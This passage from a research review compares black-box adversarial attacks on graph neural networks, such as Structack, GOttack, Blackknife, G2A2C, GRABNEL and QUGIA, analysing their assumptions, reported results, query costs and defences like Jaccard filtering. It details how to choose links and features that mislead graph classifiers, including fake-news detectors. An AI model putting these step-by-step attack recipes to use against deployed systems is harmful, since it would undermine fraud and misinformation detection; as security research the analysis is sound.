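Predicting a number for a whole graph should suit PEA better than classification, because any shift in the output counts as an error. Kohli and Sikdar tested GIN on five sets of molecules, injecting five nodes into each molecule. PEA raised the error more than the other attacks did on three of the sets. On ZINC, for example, it raised the error from 0.73 to 1.75, compared with 1.61 for random links. On AQSOL, PEA raised the error from 1.55 to 8.24, but links weighted by degree raised it to 11.51. Adding five nodes changes a small molecule drastically, since molecules in FreeSolv have fewer than nine atoms on average.

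In graph classification, accuracy fell on the six datasets tested, but a larger budget did not always cause a larger fall. PEA maximises the size of the change but does not control its direction, so it sometimes pushes a graph towards its correct class. This test included no simple baselines.

Traffic forecasting is the fairest test of the weighted links because road networks already have weighted links. The table shows the increase in average forecast error at the largest budget.

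| Road network | Error before attack | PEA | Random | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY | 1.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| PEMSD7(M) | 3.24 | 5.16 | 3.48 | 4.92 |
| PEMSD7(L) | 3.49 | 2.28 | 5.21 | 6.22 |

The degree-based attack did the most damage on two of the three networks. On the largest network, random links did more than twice as much damage as PEA, although Kohli and Sikdar describe PEA as better than random perturbations here.

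Degree may perform well because both the network's outputs and $u_1$ move closer to the square-root-of-degree pattern the more often the network propagates its features. In a deep enough SGC, PEA would become a degree rule and would not need the query.

### Filtering the input

Kohli and Sikdar stress that checking the graph before use removes much of the danger. They tested two filters on Cora with an SGC, giving the injected nodes features copied from real papers. One of them, the Jaccard filter, deletes links between nodes whose features have too little in common. With 5% injected nodes, it reduced the accuracy loss from 45.7 points to 7.1 at a lenient threshold and to 0.4 at a stricter one. The stricter threshold also deleted enough genuine links to lower clean accuracy from 86.9% to 83.5%. With 10% injected nodes, the loss was still 37.8 points at the lenient threshold and 3.7 at the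 stricter one.

The other filter replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, and losses were still about 35 points at the 5% level. This is unsurprising because PEA's links all follow one strong pattern, the kind of structure a low-rank approximation keeps.

They also recommend that software enforce the type of input it expects. A citation model that rejected fractional links would stop PEA in the form tested on citation graphs. The attacker could then switch to a version with whole links, which Kohli and Sikdar tried on molecules and hope to improve. A traffic model can't use this check because its legitimate links are also fractional.

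## The case for assuming only the graph's structure

SepAttack needs the victim model's weights, and PEA needs its outputs. An attacker who has neither can still exploit homophily, the assumption behind nearly all GNNs that linked nodes tend to share a label. Averaging over neighbors helps because of this tendency, so a link between two unlike nodes should do damage whatever the trained weights are.

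*What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) reports that gradient-based attackers, which use more information, also tend to add edges between classes. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a linear two-layer GNN on a homophilous graph, changing an edge at the target node raises the loss only if the change adds a link to another class or removes one within the class. The converse is false, since many changes that lower homophily do little damage. An attacker who sees only the graph must therefore guess which nodes belong to different classes and which links between them would do the most damage.

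### What one new link does

Suppose a paper in class A has two links, both to class A papers with three links each. Every class A paper has a feature of 1, and every class B paper has a feature of −1. With the GCN's edge weights and self-loops, the first paper's weighted average after one step is 1/3 + 2/√12, or about 0.91.

The attacker links this target to a class B paper. The target's degree, which counts the target itself, rises from 3 to 4, so the three class A papers contribute 1/4 each, or 0.75 in total. If the class B paper had two links before the attack, its degree is now 4 and it contributes −1/4, which leaves the target at 0.50. If it had 98 links, its degree is now 100 and it contributes only −1/√400, or −0.05, which leaves the target at 0.70.

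Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, express this as a formula for the "noise" of an added link:

$$LN(u,v) = \frac{DIS(u,v)}{\sqrt{(|\mathcal{N}_u|+1)(|\mathcal{N}_v|+1)}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{N}_u|$ is the degree of $u$ before the attack, counting $u$ itself, and $DIS$ measures how different the two nodes are. The low-degree paper has five times the noise of the hub. Fang and colleagues calculate $DIS$ from a GNN's outputs, so an attacker who has only the graph can calculate only the denominator.

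The advantage of low-degree nodes depends on the edge weights and on stopping after one step. The table shows the same calculation with plain averages, and then with two GCN steps, assuming that all other papers have degree 4 and link only within their own class.

| Calculation | Before the attack | Link to low-degree paper | Link to hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GCN step | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One plain average | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
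| Two GCN steps | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

A plain average weights every neighbour equally, so the new neighbour's degree makes no difference. With two GCN steps, the hub does more damage because it also passes on the features of its 98 class B neighbours. The degree argument therefore applies to a node's own features, but not to the features it passes on from other nodes.

### How Structack pairs nodes

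*Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) is an untargeted poisoning attack that only adds links, placing them between low-degree nodes that are far apart in the graph. The attacker sees only the adjacency matrix, not the features, labels, predictions or weights.

The theory extends the one-step argument to paths. In a linear GCN, the influence of a neighbour's features falls with the square root of that neighbour's degree. Hussain and colleagues argue that distance matters because GNNs expect nodes in the same densely linked community to share labels, and distant nodes probably belong to different communities.

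They checked both ideas before designing the attack. They sorted nodes into ten groups by degree, added links between randomly chosen nodes from each pair of groups, and retrained a GCN on the result. Links between low-degree nodes did the most damage. In a similar test, links between distant nodes did more damage than links between nearby ones.

Structack generalises degree to other measures of centrality, and distance to other measures of similarity. With a budget of $k$ links, it works as follows:

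1. Choose the $2k$ nodes with the lowest centrality.
2. Put the $k$ least central of these in one set and the rest in another.
3. Match each node in the first set with one in the second so that the total similarity of the pairs is as small as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such matching problems, finds the exact optimum.
4. Add a link between the two nodes of each pair.

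The five centrality measures are degree, PageRank, betweenness, closeness (how short a node's paths to all others are) and eigenvector centrality (which is high for nodes whose neighbours are central). The three similarity measures are shortest-path distance, Katz similarity (which counts paths of every length but gives short ones more weight) and the density of links between the two nodes' communities. Adding random selection to the first list and random matching to the second gives 24 versions.

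The seven best versions, which all select nodes by degree, PageRank or betweenness, did not differ significantly from one another. How nodes were selected generally mattered more than how they were matched, except on Polblogs. Compared with fully random links there, choosing low-degree nodes and linking them at random lowered accuracy by only 1.1 more points, linking random nodes across communities by 3.6, and doing both by 7.9. Polblogs has two classes, and 91% of its links stay within a class, so its communities are a good guide to its labels.

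Targeting low-centrality nodes most likely works because these nodes are easy to change, not because they strongly affect others. A new link affects the nodes at both ends, but it changes a node with few links much more than a hub. Overall accuracy counts every node once, so an attacker gains by spreading the links over nodes whose predicted class can be changed by one link.

### How close Structack comes to better-informed attacks

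Hussain and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML, Polblogs and Pubmed, allowing new links equal to 5% of the existing ones. The table gives the GCN's accuracy (in %) after each attack, averaged over five data splits and five training runs per altered graph. Structack used PageRank and Katz similarity. Metattack and PGD both have access to the features and some labels. Metattack relies on a surrogate model, while PGD needs the victim's parameters.

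| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Random links | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| Structack | 71.7 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| DICE | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | – |
| PGD | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |

Hussain and colleagues call these results comparable to the state of the art. That is fair for Cora-ML and Polblogs, where Structack comes within a point of the best attack. Polblogs has no real node features, so attackers who can see features gain nothing from them. On Cora, Structack causes about 60% of the damage PGD does, and random links alone would cause more than half of that. On Citeseer, Structack has no measurable effect, while PGD removes eight points.

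The pairing procedure also can't run as described on Polblogs. Five per cent of the graph's links is 835, which would require 1,670 different nodes, but the graph has only 1,222. The implementation must differ from the description, for instance by using some nodes more than once.

Structack's clearest advantage is how little computation it needs. With degree and community similarity, it took about three seconds on Cora and under two minutes on Pubmed. PGD took 12 minutes on Cora and 26 hours on Pubmed, where it did not fit in the graphics card's memory, and Metattack had not finished on Pubmed after three weeks. With Katz similarity, Structack took about an hour and a half on Pubmed and used around 14 gigabytes of memory instead of one. DICE needs as little computation as the fastest versions of Structack, but it also needs the labels.

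Structack is also easier to detect. Hussain and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether an attack had visibly changed the distribution of degrees or clustering (how often a node's neighbours link to each other). On Cora, Structack with degree or PageRank selection passed the test only up to 0.75% added links, compared with 2.5% for random links and 7.5% for PGD. At the 5% budget used to measure accuracy, Structack and Metattack would fail on all five graphs, while PGD would fail only on Pubmed.

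### Why a hub suits one attack and not the other

Structack changes links, while the random-walk attacks by Ma and colleagues change features. This difference may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Ma and colleagues look for the most influential nodes and find that influence grows with degree, and Hussain and colleagues present their own finding as the reverse.

The same edge weights explain both results. In a one-step GCN where all the neighbours have degree 4, a hub of degree 100 has a weight of 0.05 at each neighbour, and a node of degree 4 has a weight of 0.25. The hub's weights add up to about 5 over all the nodes it reaches, including itself, and the other node's add up to 1. An attacker who changes a node's features uses all of its existing links at once and should therefore prefer the hub, whereas an attacker who adds one link gets only that link's weight, which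 is five times larger for the low-degree node.

The node's role in the attack also matters. In a feature attack, the altered node is a source of damage that occurs mostly at other nodes. In Structack, each chosen node is also a target whose own prediction may change. Having many neighbours makes a hub a strong source but a poor target.

### Where GOttack still needs a surrogate

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses the graph's structure in finer detail than Structack but needs more information. It is a targeted poisoning attack that adds or removes links at the target itself.

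The method describes each node by its positions in small subgraphs called graphlets, which are connected patterns of at most five nodes. An orbit is a set of positions in a graphlet that symmetry makes interchangeable. In a path of three nodes, for example, the two ends form one orbit and the middle node forms another. The 30 graphlets contain 73 orbits in total. Alom and colleagues count how often each node occupies each orbit and label the node by its two most frequent orbits.

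GOttack considers only nodes with the label 1518. Orbit 15 is the end of a five-node path, and orbit 18 is the end of the long arm of a path that forks. Alom and colleagues regard such nodes as peripheral, and therefore likely to differ in class from the target. Between about 3% and 24% of nodes qualify, depending on the graph. The attack then works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate GCN on the labelled nodes and remove its nonlinear steps, so that its class scores are $\hat{A}^2XW$.
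2. List every link between the target and a 1518 node that the attacker could add or remove.
3. For each candidate, update the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ and calculate how far the surrogate's scores now favour a wrong class.
4. Make the change with the highest score.

Structure therefore determines only which nodes enter the search. The first step needs features and labels, and trains the surrogate with gradients. The third step, as written, evaluates a loss for each candidate without differentiating it, so the link is chosen without gradients. Alom and colleagues nevertheless describe their approach as gradient-based.

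Gradient-based attacks also supplied the evidence for choosing these orbits. Alom and colleagues counted how often Nettack picks 1518 nodes for its first change:

| Graph | Share of nodes labelled 1518 (%) | Share of Nettack's first changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0 | 77.0 |
| Citeseer | 22.0 | 51.6 |
| Polblogs | 9.4 | 97.5 |
| Pubmed | 20.1 | 25.0 |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The preference is strong on three graphs but slight or absent on the other two, so the claim of a universal strategy is hard to support. Low degree may partly explain the preference, because a node with one link can only be at the end of a path, and the GCN's weights already favour links to such nodes.

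According to a theorem in the paper, nodes in orbits 15 and 18 are the best candidates for reaching remote parts of the graph, because random walks take longest to arrive at them. However, a node's position in a small subgraph does not determine its position in the whole graph. For example, the middle node of a nine-node path is the end of two five-node paths, but it is also the most central node of the full path.

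### What GOttack gains

Alom and colleagues attacked 40 nodes in each of five runs, using a GCN, a GIN and GraphSAGE on five graphs. With one edge change, GOttack had the highest misclassification rate in seven of the 15 settings, including one tie. Six of those seven leads are below 0.7 points, and one node in one run changes the rate by half a point.

The paper reports an overall rate of 52.1% for GOttack and 47.0% for Nettack, which came second, using medians across the 15 settings. The mean is 45.9% for GOttack and slightly higher, at 46.3%, for SGA, a gradient attack restricted to the target's surroundings. In a later benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, who include the four people who wrote the GOttack paper, GOttack did slightly worse than Nettack against a GCN on Cora and Citeseer.

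GOttack was unlikely to improve much on Nettack, because it scores links in much the same way but considers fewer of them, and a smaller search can't find a link that scores higher than the best one overall. Alom and colleagues accept that an exhaustive search could do as well and present the restriction as a way to save time. They report in the abstract that GOttack takes about 55% of the time of its fastest competitor. That figure matches only the comparison with Nettack on BlogCatalog, where GOttack took 512 seconds and Nettack 917, but the three other gradient attacks were all faster than GOttack on that dataset.

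### When linked nodes differ

Structure-only attacks rely on the assumptions that links between classes harm the model's predictions and that distance or a peripheral position indicates a difference in class. Either assumption can fail on heterophilous graphs.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the first assumption fails only under certain conditions. Linking a target to a node of another class still raises the loss if the target's number of links is at most the number of classes minus two. If both nodes have many links and homophily is low enough, the effect reverses, and adding links within a class or removing links between classes does harm instead. For example, with five classes and a target with ten links, the reversal requires the other node to have at least seven links. If the other node has 20, the reversal also requires that fewer than about 8% of a node's neighbours share its class.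 Structack is partly protected from this reversal because it favours low-degree nodes, although with only two classes the limit is zero, so every node with a link exceeds it.

The second assumption is more fragile. In a two-class graph where every link joins opposite classes, two connected nodes share a class exactly when they are an even number of steps apart, so an attacker can't infer a partner's class just from its being farther away. Fang and colleagues limit their analysis to homophilous graphs for related reasons, since GNNs built for heterophily often combine neighbours in other ways.

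The published tests include few graphs with low homophily. Alom and colleagues report homophily between 0.74 and 0.91 for four of Structack's five graphs, and the fifth, Cora-ML, is another citation graph. The original GOttack paper tests only one low-homophily graph, BlogCatalog, where 40% of links join nodes of the same class. With six classes of equal size, random links would give about 17%, so BlogCatalog is still more homophilous than chance. On BlogCatalog, a single GOttack change misled a GCN on 22.0% of targets, compared with 12.1% for a random change and 33.1% for PRBCD, a gradient attack that searches one block of edges at a time. Ngo and colleagues' later benchmark includes Squirrel and Chameleon, which they class as heterophilous.

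Some architectures also depend less on neighbours being similar. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from those of its neighbours, and Zhu and colleagues prove for a linear model that giving the node's own features more weight reduces the damage from a harmful link. GraphSAGE seems more vulnerable than the GCN in GOttack's results, where one change misled it on 59.1% of Cora targets and the GCN on 41.5%. But a random change also misled GraphSAGE more often, on 19.1% of targets compared with 2.1% for the GCN. Subtracting the random-change rates leaves about 40 points for each model on Cora, and on Citeseer about 31 for GraphSAGE and 44 for the GCN.

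## The case for learning from the victim, by surrogate or by query

Random-walk, graph-filter and structure-only attacks all exploit a property that many GNNs share, so they may fail on a victim that lacks it. The rival view is that an attacker gains more from information about the specific task and victim. A node's degree is the same whether the labels are research subjects or types of fraud, so a rule based on degree alone ignores the labels. It also can't adapt when a victim responds unexpectedly.

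Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* that a search guided by the victim model's outputs depends less on existing architectures than the attacks of Ma and colleagues and of Chang and colleagues, and should work better on new ones. An attacker who cannot get those outputs can still learn about the task by training a surrogate.

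### What a surrogate learns and what it assumes

Nettack, the standard surrogate attack, uses the same kind of linear two-layer GCN as GOttack. The attacker scores each permitted change to the graph by its effect on a target node $t$ with true class $c^*$:

$$\max_{c \neq c^*} [\hat{A}^2XW]_{tc} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{tc^*}$$

The score is positive when the surrogate misclassifies the target. The attacker makes the highest-scoring change and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

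The attacker learns $W$ from the labels, so it captures, for example, which words indicate which subject. But the attacker does not learn $\hat{A}^2$ from data and instead assumes that the victim spreads features as a two-layer GCN does. Nettack therefore uses information about the task but still relies on an assumption about the victim's architecture, as does GAIM with its SGC surrogate.

The five-node graph shows how a change chosen on a surrogate can fail on the victim. Node 5 has a word count of 2 and its only neighbour, node 4, has a count of 6, so the average over the two is 4. Linking node 5 to node 2, which has a count of 0, lowers the average to 2.67. The change would therefore look effective on a surrogate that averages. But a GraphSAGE victim that takes the maximum over the neighbours would, ignoring weights, still receive 6 from node 4.

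The Black-Box Gradient Attack (2021) removes a different requirement, the true labels. It trains its surrogate on guessed labels, called pseudo-labels, and follows the surrogate's gradients. If the pseudo-labels group nodes differently from the real classes, those gradients will be a poor guide to which changes matter. The attack needs less knowledge of the task, but it still depends just as much on the surrogate's architecture.

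### A surrogate built from a partial view

Both of these attacks assume that the attacker can see the whole graph, but *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the links of the nodes under attack. The paper studies heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of node and link. In the IMDB dataset, for example, films link to actors and directors, and the victim predicts each film's genre.

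The attacker never queries the victim or learns its architecture, but does need the true labels of all the target nodes, their features, and the features of their neighbours and of possible new neighbours. The attack works as follows:

1. Pool the visible links of all the targets and train a surrogate on the targets' true labels. The surrogate is a relational GCN, which learns separate weights for each type of link.
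2. For each target, list the links that the attacker could delete and the new links that could replace them.
3. Give each candidate a strength between 0 and 1, and follow the surrogate's gradient towards a wrong prediction.
4. Round the result into pairs of one deletion and one addition of the same type, so that the target's degree does not change.

In the third step, the attacker also penalises new links to nodes that are less similar to the target than its old neighbours were. A small classifier, trained alongside the attack to recognise altered neighbourhoods, steers the changes away from patterns a detector might flag. Blackknife uses gradients, but it is a good test of how well a surrogate can work without information from the victim.

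Gao and colleagues attacked five architectures, all different from the surrogate's. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified targets that each attack caused the model to misclassify. Their attack used three rewirings, and the rivals used six separate edge changes. HGAttack and GHAttack are earlier attacks on heterogeneous graphs, and RL-S2V is the reinforcement-learning attack that Chang and colleagues also used as a baseline.

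| Victim | ACM, Blackknife | ACM, better of HGAttack and GHAttack | ACM, RL-S2V | DBLP, Blackknife | DBLP, better of HGAttack and GHAttack | DBLP, RL-S2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 76.3 | 42.8 | 11.5 | 72.5 | 38.8 | 22.8 |
| HGT | 84.3 | 40.8 | 9.8 | 69.0 | 59.2 | 47.7 |
| SimpleHGN | 82.5 | 43.2 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 45.7 |
| RE-GNN | 74.2 | 30.0 | 7.7 | 66.5 | 61.3 | 51.8 |
| SeHGNN | 75.5 | 95.2 | 12.8 | 72.8 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

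Across three datasets and three budgets, Blackknife did best in 41 of 45 settings. Three of the four exceptions were on SeHGNN with the ACM dataset, where HGAttack was far ahead. Blackknife's success rate varies by at most about ten points between victims on either dataset in the table, so it does not seem to depend on any single architecture. However, Gao and colleagues did not attack a relational GCN, so their results do not show how much the mismatch weakened the attack.

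Random rewiring alone would achieve a good part of Blackknife's success against HGT. Blackknife beat it by 52.5 percentage points on ACM, 28.0 on DBLP and 24.2 on IMDB, which implies that random rewiring misled roughly 30–40% of the targets. A separately trained detector of altered neighbourhoods reduced Blackknife's success against HGT from 84.3% to 64.7% on ACM and from 69.0% to 51.0% on DBLP.

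The labels are the least realistic requirement. In the experiments, the attacker knew the true class of 10% of the nodes the victim had to classify, and trained the surrogate on exactly the nodes under attack. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less applicable when the attacker can observe only a few targets.

### Reinforcement learning from the victim's answers

The alternative to a surrogate is derivative-free optimisation, which improves an input using only a function's output values. Here the function is the victim, and each value requires a query. The methods differ mainly in their rule for picking the next input.

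RL-S2V trains an agent to attack a graph through a series of edge changes, rewarding it when the victim's prediction changes. It needs only predicted labels as feedback. As Wan and colleagues point out, the agent must first train with many queries on a separate set of graphs, after which it can attack a new graph in one go. Even after this training, RL-S2V did less damage to a GCN in Chang and colleagues' 2020 tests than GF-Attack, which uses no queries.

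Gao and colleagues' results for RL-S2V are also odd, because its success against HAN on DBLP fell from 29.2% with two edge changes to 11.2% with four. An attacker can leave part of a larger budget unused, so the agent was probably poorly trained for this task. Blackknife's lead over RL-S2V is therefore weak evidence against queries in general.

Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Let Graph be the Go Board*, present G2A2C, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to inject new nodes. It trains three small GNNs. One generates the new node's features, another chooses its links, and the third predicts the total reward. After adding each link, the attacker queries the victim and receives a reward equal to the rise in the target's loss, plus a bonus if the prediction changes. The loss measures how far the victim's output has moved from its original prediction, so the attacker needs class probabilities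 but no true labels.

The three networks learn by gradients, but no gradient passes through the victim or a surrogate classifier. The attacker trains networks because there are too many options to compare them all. In *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier version of the work, Ju and colleagues calculate that 20 features can be chosen from 1,000 in more than $10^{41}$ ways.

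With one injected node and one link per target, G2A2C raised a GCN's error from 18.4% to 36.3% on Cora and from 8.5% to 98.7% on part of Reddit. With Nettack's links on the Reddit graph, giving the new node features generated by G2A2C instead of random ones raised the error from 31.2% to 63.2%.

Ju and colleagues argue that surrogate attacks weaken when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. They tested this by changing the victim while rival attacks kept their GCN surrogate. The table gives the error rates (in %) for their attack, G2A2C, and for TDGIA, one of the strongest rivals.

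| Victim | Cora, TDGIA | Cora, G2A2C | Citeseer, TDGIA | Citeseer, G2A2C | Pubmed, TDGIA | Pubmed, G2A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29.5 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 67.2 | 74.1 |
| SGC | 35.2 | 41.6 | 51.2 | 53.8 | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| GAT | 28.3 | 33.4 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 81.2 | 85.0 |
| APPNP | 29.1 | 36.4 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 69.6 | 82.9 |

G2A2C does more damage than TDGIA in every cell, but its lead shrinks from an average of 6.3 points on the GCN to 5.3 on the other three victims. If the lead came from avoiding a mismatched surrogate, it should grow when the victim is not a GCN. TDGIA loses at most 1.2 points when the victim changes, while G2A2C loses up to 2.9. The comparison is imperfect because the paper gives error rates before the attack only for the GCN, but it suggests that direct feedback helps for reasons other than a mismatch in architecture.

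### Bayesian optimisation with a query limit

Ju and colleagues do not report how many queries G2A2C needs. Wan and colleagues treat that number as the main thing an attacker should limit, and their method, GRABNEL, is designed to get as much information as possible from each answer. It attacks models that classify whole graphs, such as proteins or chains of tweets. Nettack is hard to apply to this task because the attacker has no labelled training graphs from which to build a surrogate.

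The GRABNEL attacker sees the victim's class probabilities and proceeds in stages, each of which looks for one edge to flip:

1. Query the victim with several versions of the graph that differ from the current one by a single edge. Record how close each comes to a wrong prediction.
2. Describe each version by counting the kinds of neighbourhood it contains, using the Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure. This repeatedly gives each node a new label based on its old label and those of its neighbours.
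3. Fit a Bayesian linear regression that predicts the victim's response from these counts, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. Run a genetic search over possible flips, using the regression to find those with the most promising combination of predicted damage and uncertainty. This search requires no queries.
5. Query the victim with the best candidates and update the regression. If the stage's queries run out before the prediction changes, keep the most damaging flip and start the next stage.

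Wan and colleagues use the term "surrogate" for a regression that predicts how the victim's output changes with small changes to one graph, rather than for a stand-in classifier. They fit the regression to the victim's outputs.

The attacker may still be relying on the way GNNs usually gather information from neighbours. The Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure does much the same, averaging continuous features, so its counts might not capture how a very different victim responds. But the regression's weights are learned from the victim, so an unhelpful description of the graph may only waste queries, whereas a fixed rule would keep leading the attacker to the wrong edges.

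The main tests allowed flips equal to 3% of the square of the number of nodes, and 40 queries per permitted flip, up to 20,000 queries per graph. A graph of 100 nodes could have 300 flips and 12,000 queries. The table shows the victims' accuracy (in %) after each attack. The gradient attack has full access to the victim's weights.

| Attack | IMDB-M, GCN | PROTEINS, GCN | COLLAB, GCN | IMDB-M, GIN | PROTEINS, GIN | COLLAB, GIN |
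|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50.5 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 48.9 | 70.5 | 80.8 |
| Random search | 47.4 | 19.5 | 67.0 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 73.0 |
| Genetic search | 47.8 | 14.9 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 72.3 |
| Gradient | 39.3 | 50.6 | 36.7 | 37.6 | 11.9 | 54.0 |
| GRABNEL | 45.2 | 10.8 | 35.4 | 38.2 | 10.7 | 57.3 |

GRABNEL beats random and genetic search in all six settings and the gradient attack in three. The generous budget accounts for much of the damage on PROTEINS, where random search alone reduces the GCN's accuracy to 19.5%. The choice of queries matters more on COLLAB, whose graphs are larger. Wan and colleagues also found that random search did very well on some tasks when it also worked one edge at a time, although it needed more queries than the full method.

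The best evidence that GRABNEL works on unfamiliar victims comes from attacks on Graph U-Net, which repeatedly shrinks a graph before classifying it. On PROTEINS, random and genetic search lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 75.0%, while GRABNEL lowered it to 58.8%.

Wan and colleagues also attacked a fake-news detector by adding accounts and replies to chains of tweets, which reduced its effectiveness by about a third. Random search did reasonably well here too because the chains are short. The attack almost never attached the added accounts to the original tweet and connected them to peripheral accounts instead. It therefore favored low-degree nodes, much as Structack does, although it had no rule about degree.

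### Evolutionary search and the wrong-prior argument

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, argue that a surrogate brings its own "prior biases" to a new victim. Their attack, QUGIA, injects nodes after training and uses an evolutionary search to choose their features. It works as follows:

1. Choose a node with many neighbours in the test set, and link a new node to it and to some of those neighbours.
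2. Copy the chosen node's features to the new node, then switch a fixed number of them to their minimum or maximum value.
3. Query the victim and calculate how close the chosen node and its neighbours are to wrong predictions.
4. Keep the new set of switched features if it does more damage than the last set. Use the record of past trials to decide which features to try next, with less exploration as the search goes on.

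The attacker needs class scores. The algorithm also takes node labels, though the victim's predictions on the clean graph might work in place of the labels. The printed formula for learning from past trials credits a feature when switching it on fails to increase the damage. This is probably a misprint, since it would steer the search in the wrong direction.

Liu and colleagues used six datasets to test three undefended models (GCN, GAT and APPNP) and three defended ones that use similarity between nodes to resist injected links. The table shows average results (in %) after the attacker added nodes equal to 5% of the graph. HAO is an add-on that keeps injected nodes similar to their neighbours.

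| Attack | Cora, undefended | Cora, defended | Citeseer, undefended | Citeseer, defended | Pubmed, undefended | Pubmed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDGIA | 89.8 | 98.3 | 91.9 | 98.9 | 92.7 | 98.9 |
| ATDGIA with HAO | 92.4 | 90.8 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
| G2A2C | 95.3 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 99.7 | 97.4 | 93.5 |
| QUGIA | 81.5 | 81.8 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 82.0 | 83.3 |

The paper calls these figures test accuracy, but GNNs normally score well below 90% on Cora even without an attack, so the figures are more likely the share of originally correct predictions that stayed correct under attack. If so, QUGIA overturned about 16–18% of those predictions, and the defences made little difference because each injected node closely resembles the nodes around it.

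QUGIA did the most damage in all 36 combinations of dataset, budget and defence. This does not confirm the argument about wrong priors, because Liu and colleagues gave every surrogate the same architecture as its victim, which should have favoured the surrogate attacks. QUGIA's advantage must come from something else, such as direct feedback from the victim or the use of one node to attack several neighbours.

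Attack rankings can change from one study to another. In Liu and colleagues' tests at the 5% budget, G2A2C did less damage to undefended models than TDGIA on all six datasets, the reverse of what Ju and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues attribute G2A2C's weak results to its focus on one target at a time. They also limited it to the same number of queries per node as QUGIA, which may be too few for a reinforcement learner.

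Evolutionary search has also done well at changing existing edges, as in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' genetic search.

### What the queries cost

| Attack | What the attacker needs beforehand | Feedback from the victim | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Graph, features, some labels | None | None |
| Black-Box Gradient Attack | Graph, features | None | None |
| Blackknife | Targets' links and true labels, nearby features | None | None |
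| RL-S2V | Separate graphs for practice | Predicted labels | Many during practice |
| G2A2C | Graph, features | Class probabilities | Not reported |
| GRABNEL | The graph under attack | Class probabilities | 40 per permitted flip, at most 20,000 per graph |
| QUGIA | Graph, features, node labels | Class scores | Limited, but the paper does not give the limit |

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that queries cost money and that making many of them raises the risk of detection. GRABNEL's queries could be particularly easy to spot, because each stage sends many graphs that differ by only an edge or two. An operator could log, limit or refuse such requests.

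These experiments also assume that the attacker can test an altered graph in private. On a live social network, the attacker might have to create the accounts and post the replies before seeing how the detector responds, and every failed trial would then leave evidence.

GRABNEL, G2A2C and QUGIA would be weaker against a victim that returns only labels, because all three look for small shifts in its probabilities towards a wrong prediction. With labels alone, most trials look identical until one succeeds. RL-S2V can work with labels, but its results are the weakest of the four.

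Larger graphs make the search harder. GRABNEL's formula for the query limit reaches its cap of 20,000 at about 130 nodes. Without the cap, it would allow 8.8 million queries on a graph the size of Cora. QUGIA avoids some of this growth by choosing links with a simple rule and searching only over features. Kohli and Sikdar's PEA replaces the search with a formula, so it needs only one query.

Researchers who avoid queries altogether reply that an attacker often can't see the victim's outputs. Gao and colleagues design Blackknife for this case, and Ma and colleagues had earlier made the same point for random walks. But an attacker without queries must get the missing information elsewhere, and the true labels that Blackknife uses may be harder to obtain than a few hundred of the victim's predictions.

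Wan and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. An attacker who knows something about the architecture could use Ma and colleagues' importance scores to decide which nodes GRABNEL tries first. A poor guess about the architecture would waste some queries at the start of the search, but the attacker could still correct it using the victim's outputs.

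## Do attacks built on one architecture work on others?

An attacker who can't query the victim has to design the attack for another network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it still damages the victim. Transfer is plausible because most GNNs pass messages along the same links, so a node that influences many others in one architecture probably influences many in another.

The table compares three common rules on the five-node graph. It shows the total weight that each node's features receive when all five nodes update once.

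| Node | Plain average | GCN weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 2 |

Node 1 ranks first and node 4 second under every rule, so an attacker who could alter the features of two nodes would choose the same pair without knowing which rule the victim uses. The lower ranks vary with the rule. Two layers of summation give totals of 11, 6, 6, 9 and 5, which puts node 5 last, while two layers of plain averaging leave it third.

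This agreement covers only the choice of nodes. The attacker must also decide which features to change and in which direction, and the links determine neither.

### Architectures that weaken the pattern

Learned attention can reverse the ranking. Suppose node 1 is a survey paper whose vocabulary differs from its neighbours', and a GAT has learned to give it no weight when updating nodes 2, 3 and 4. If the attention is otherwise even, the totals become 0.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 1, so the hub is now the least useful node to attack.

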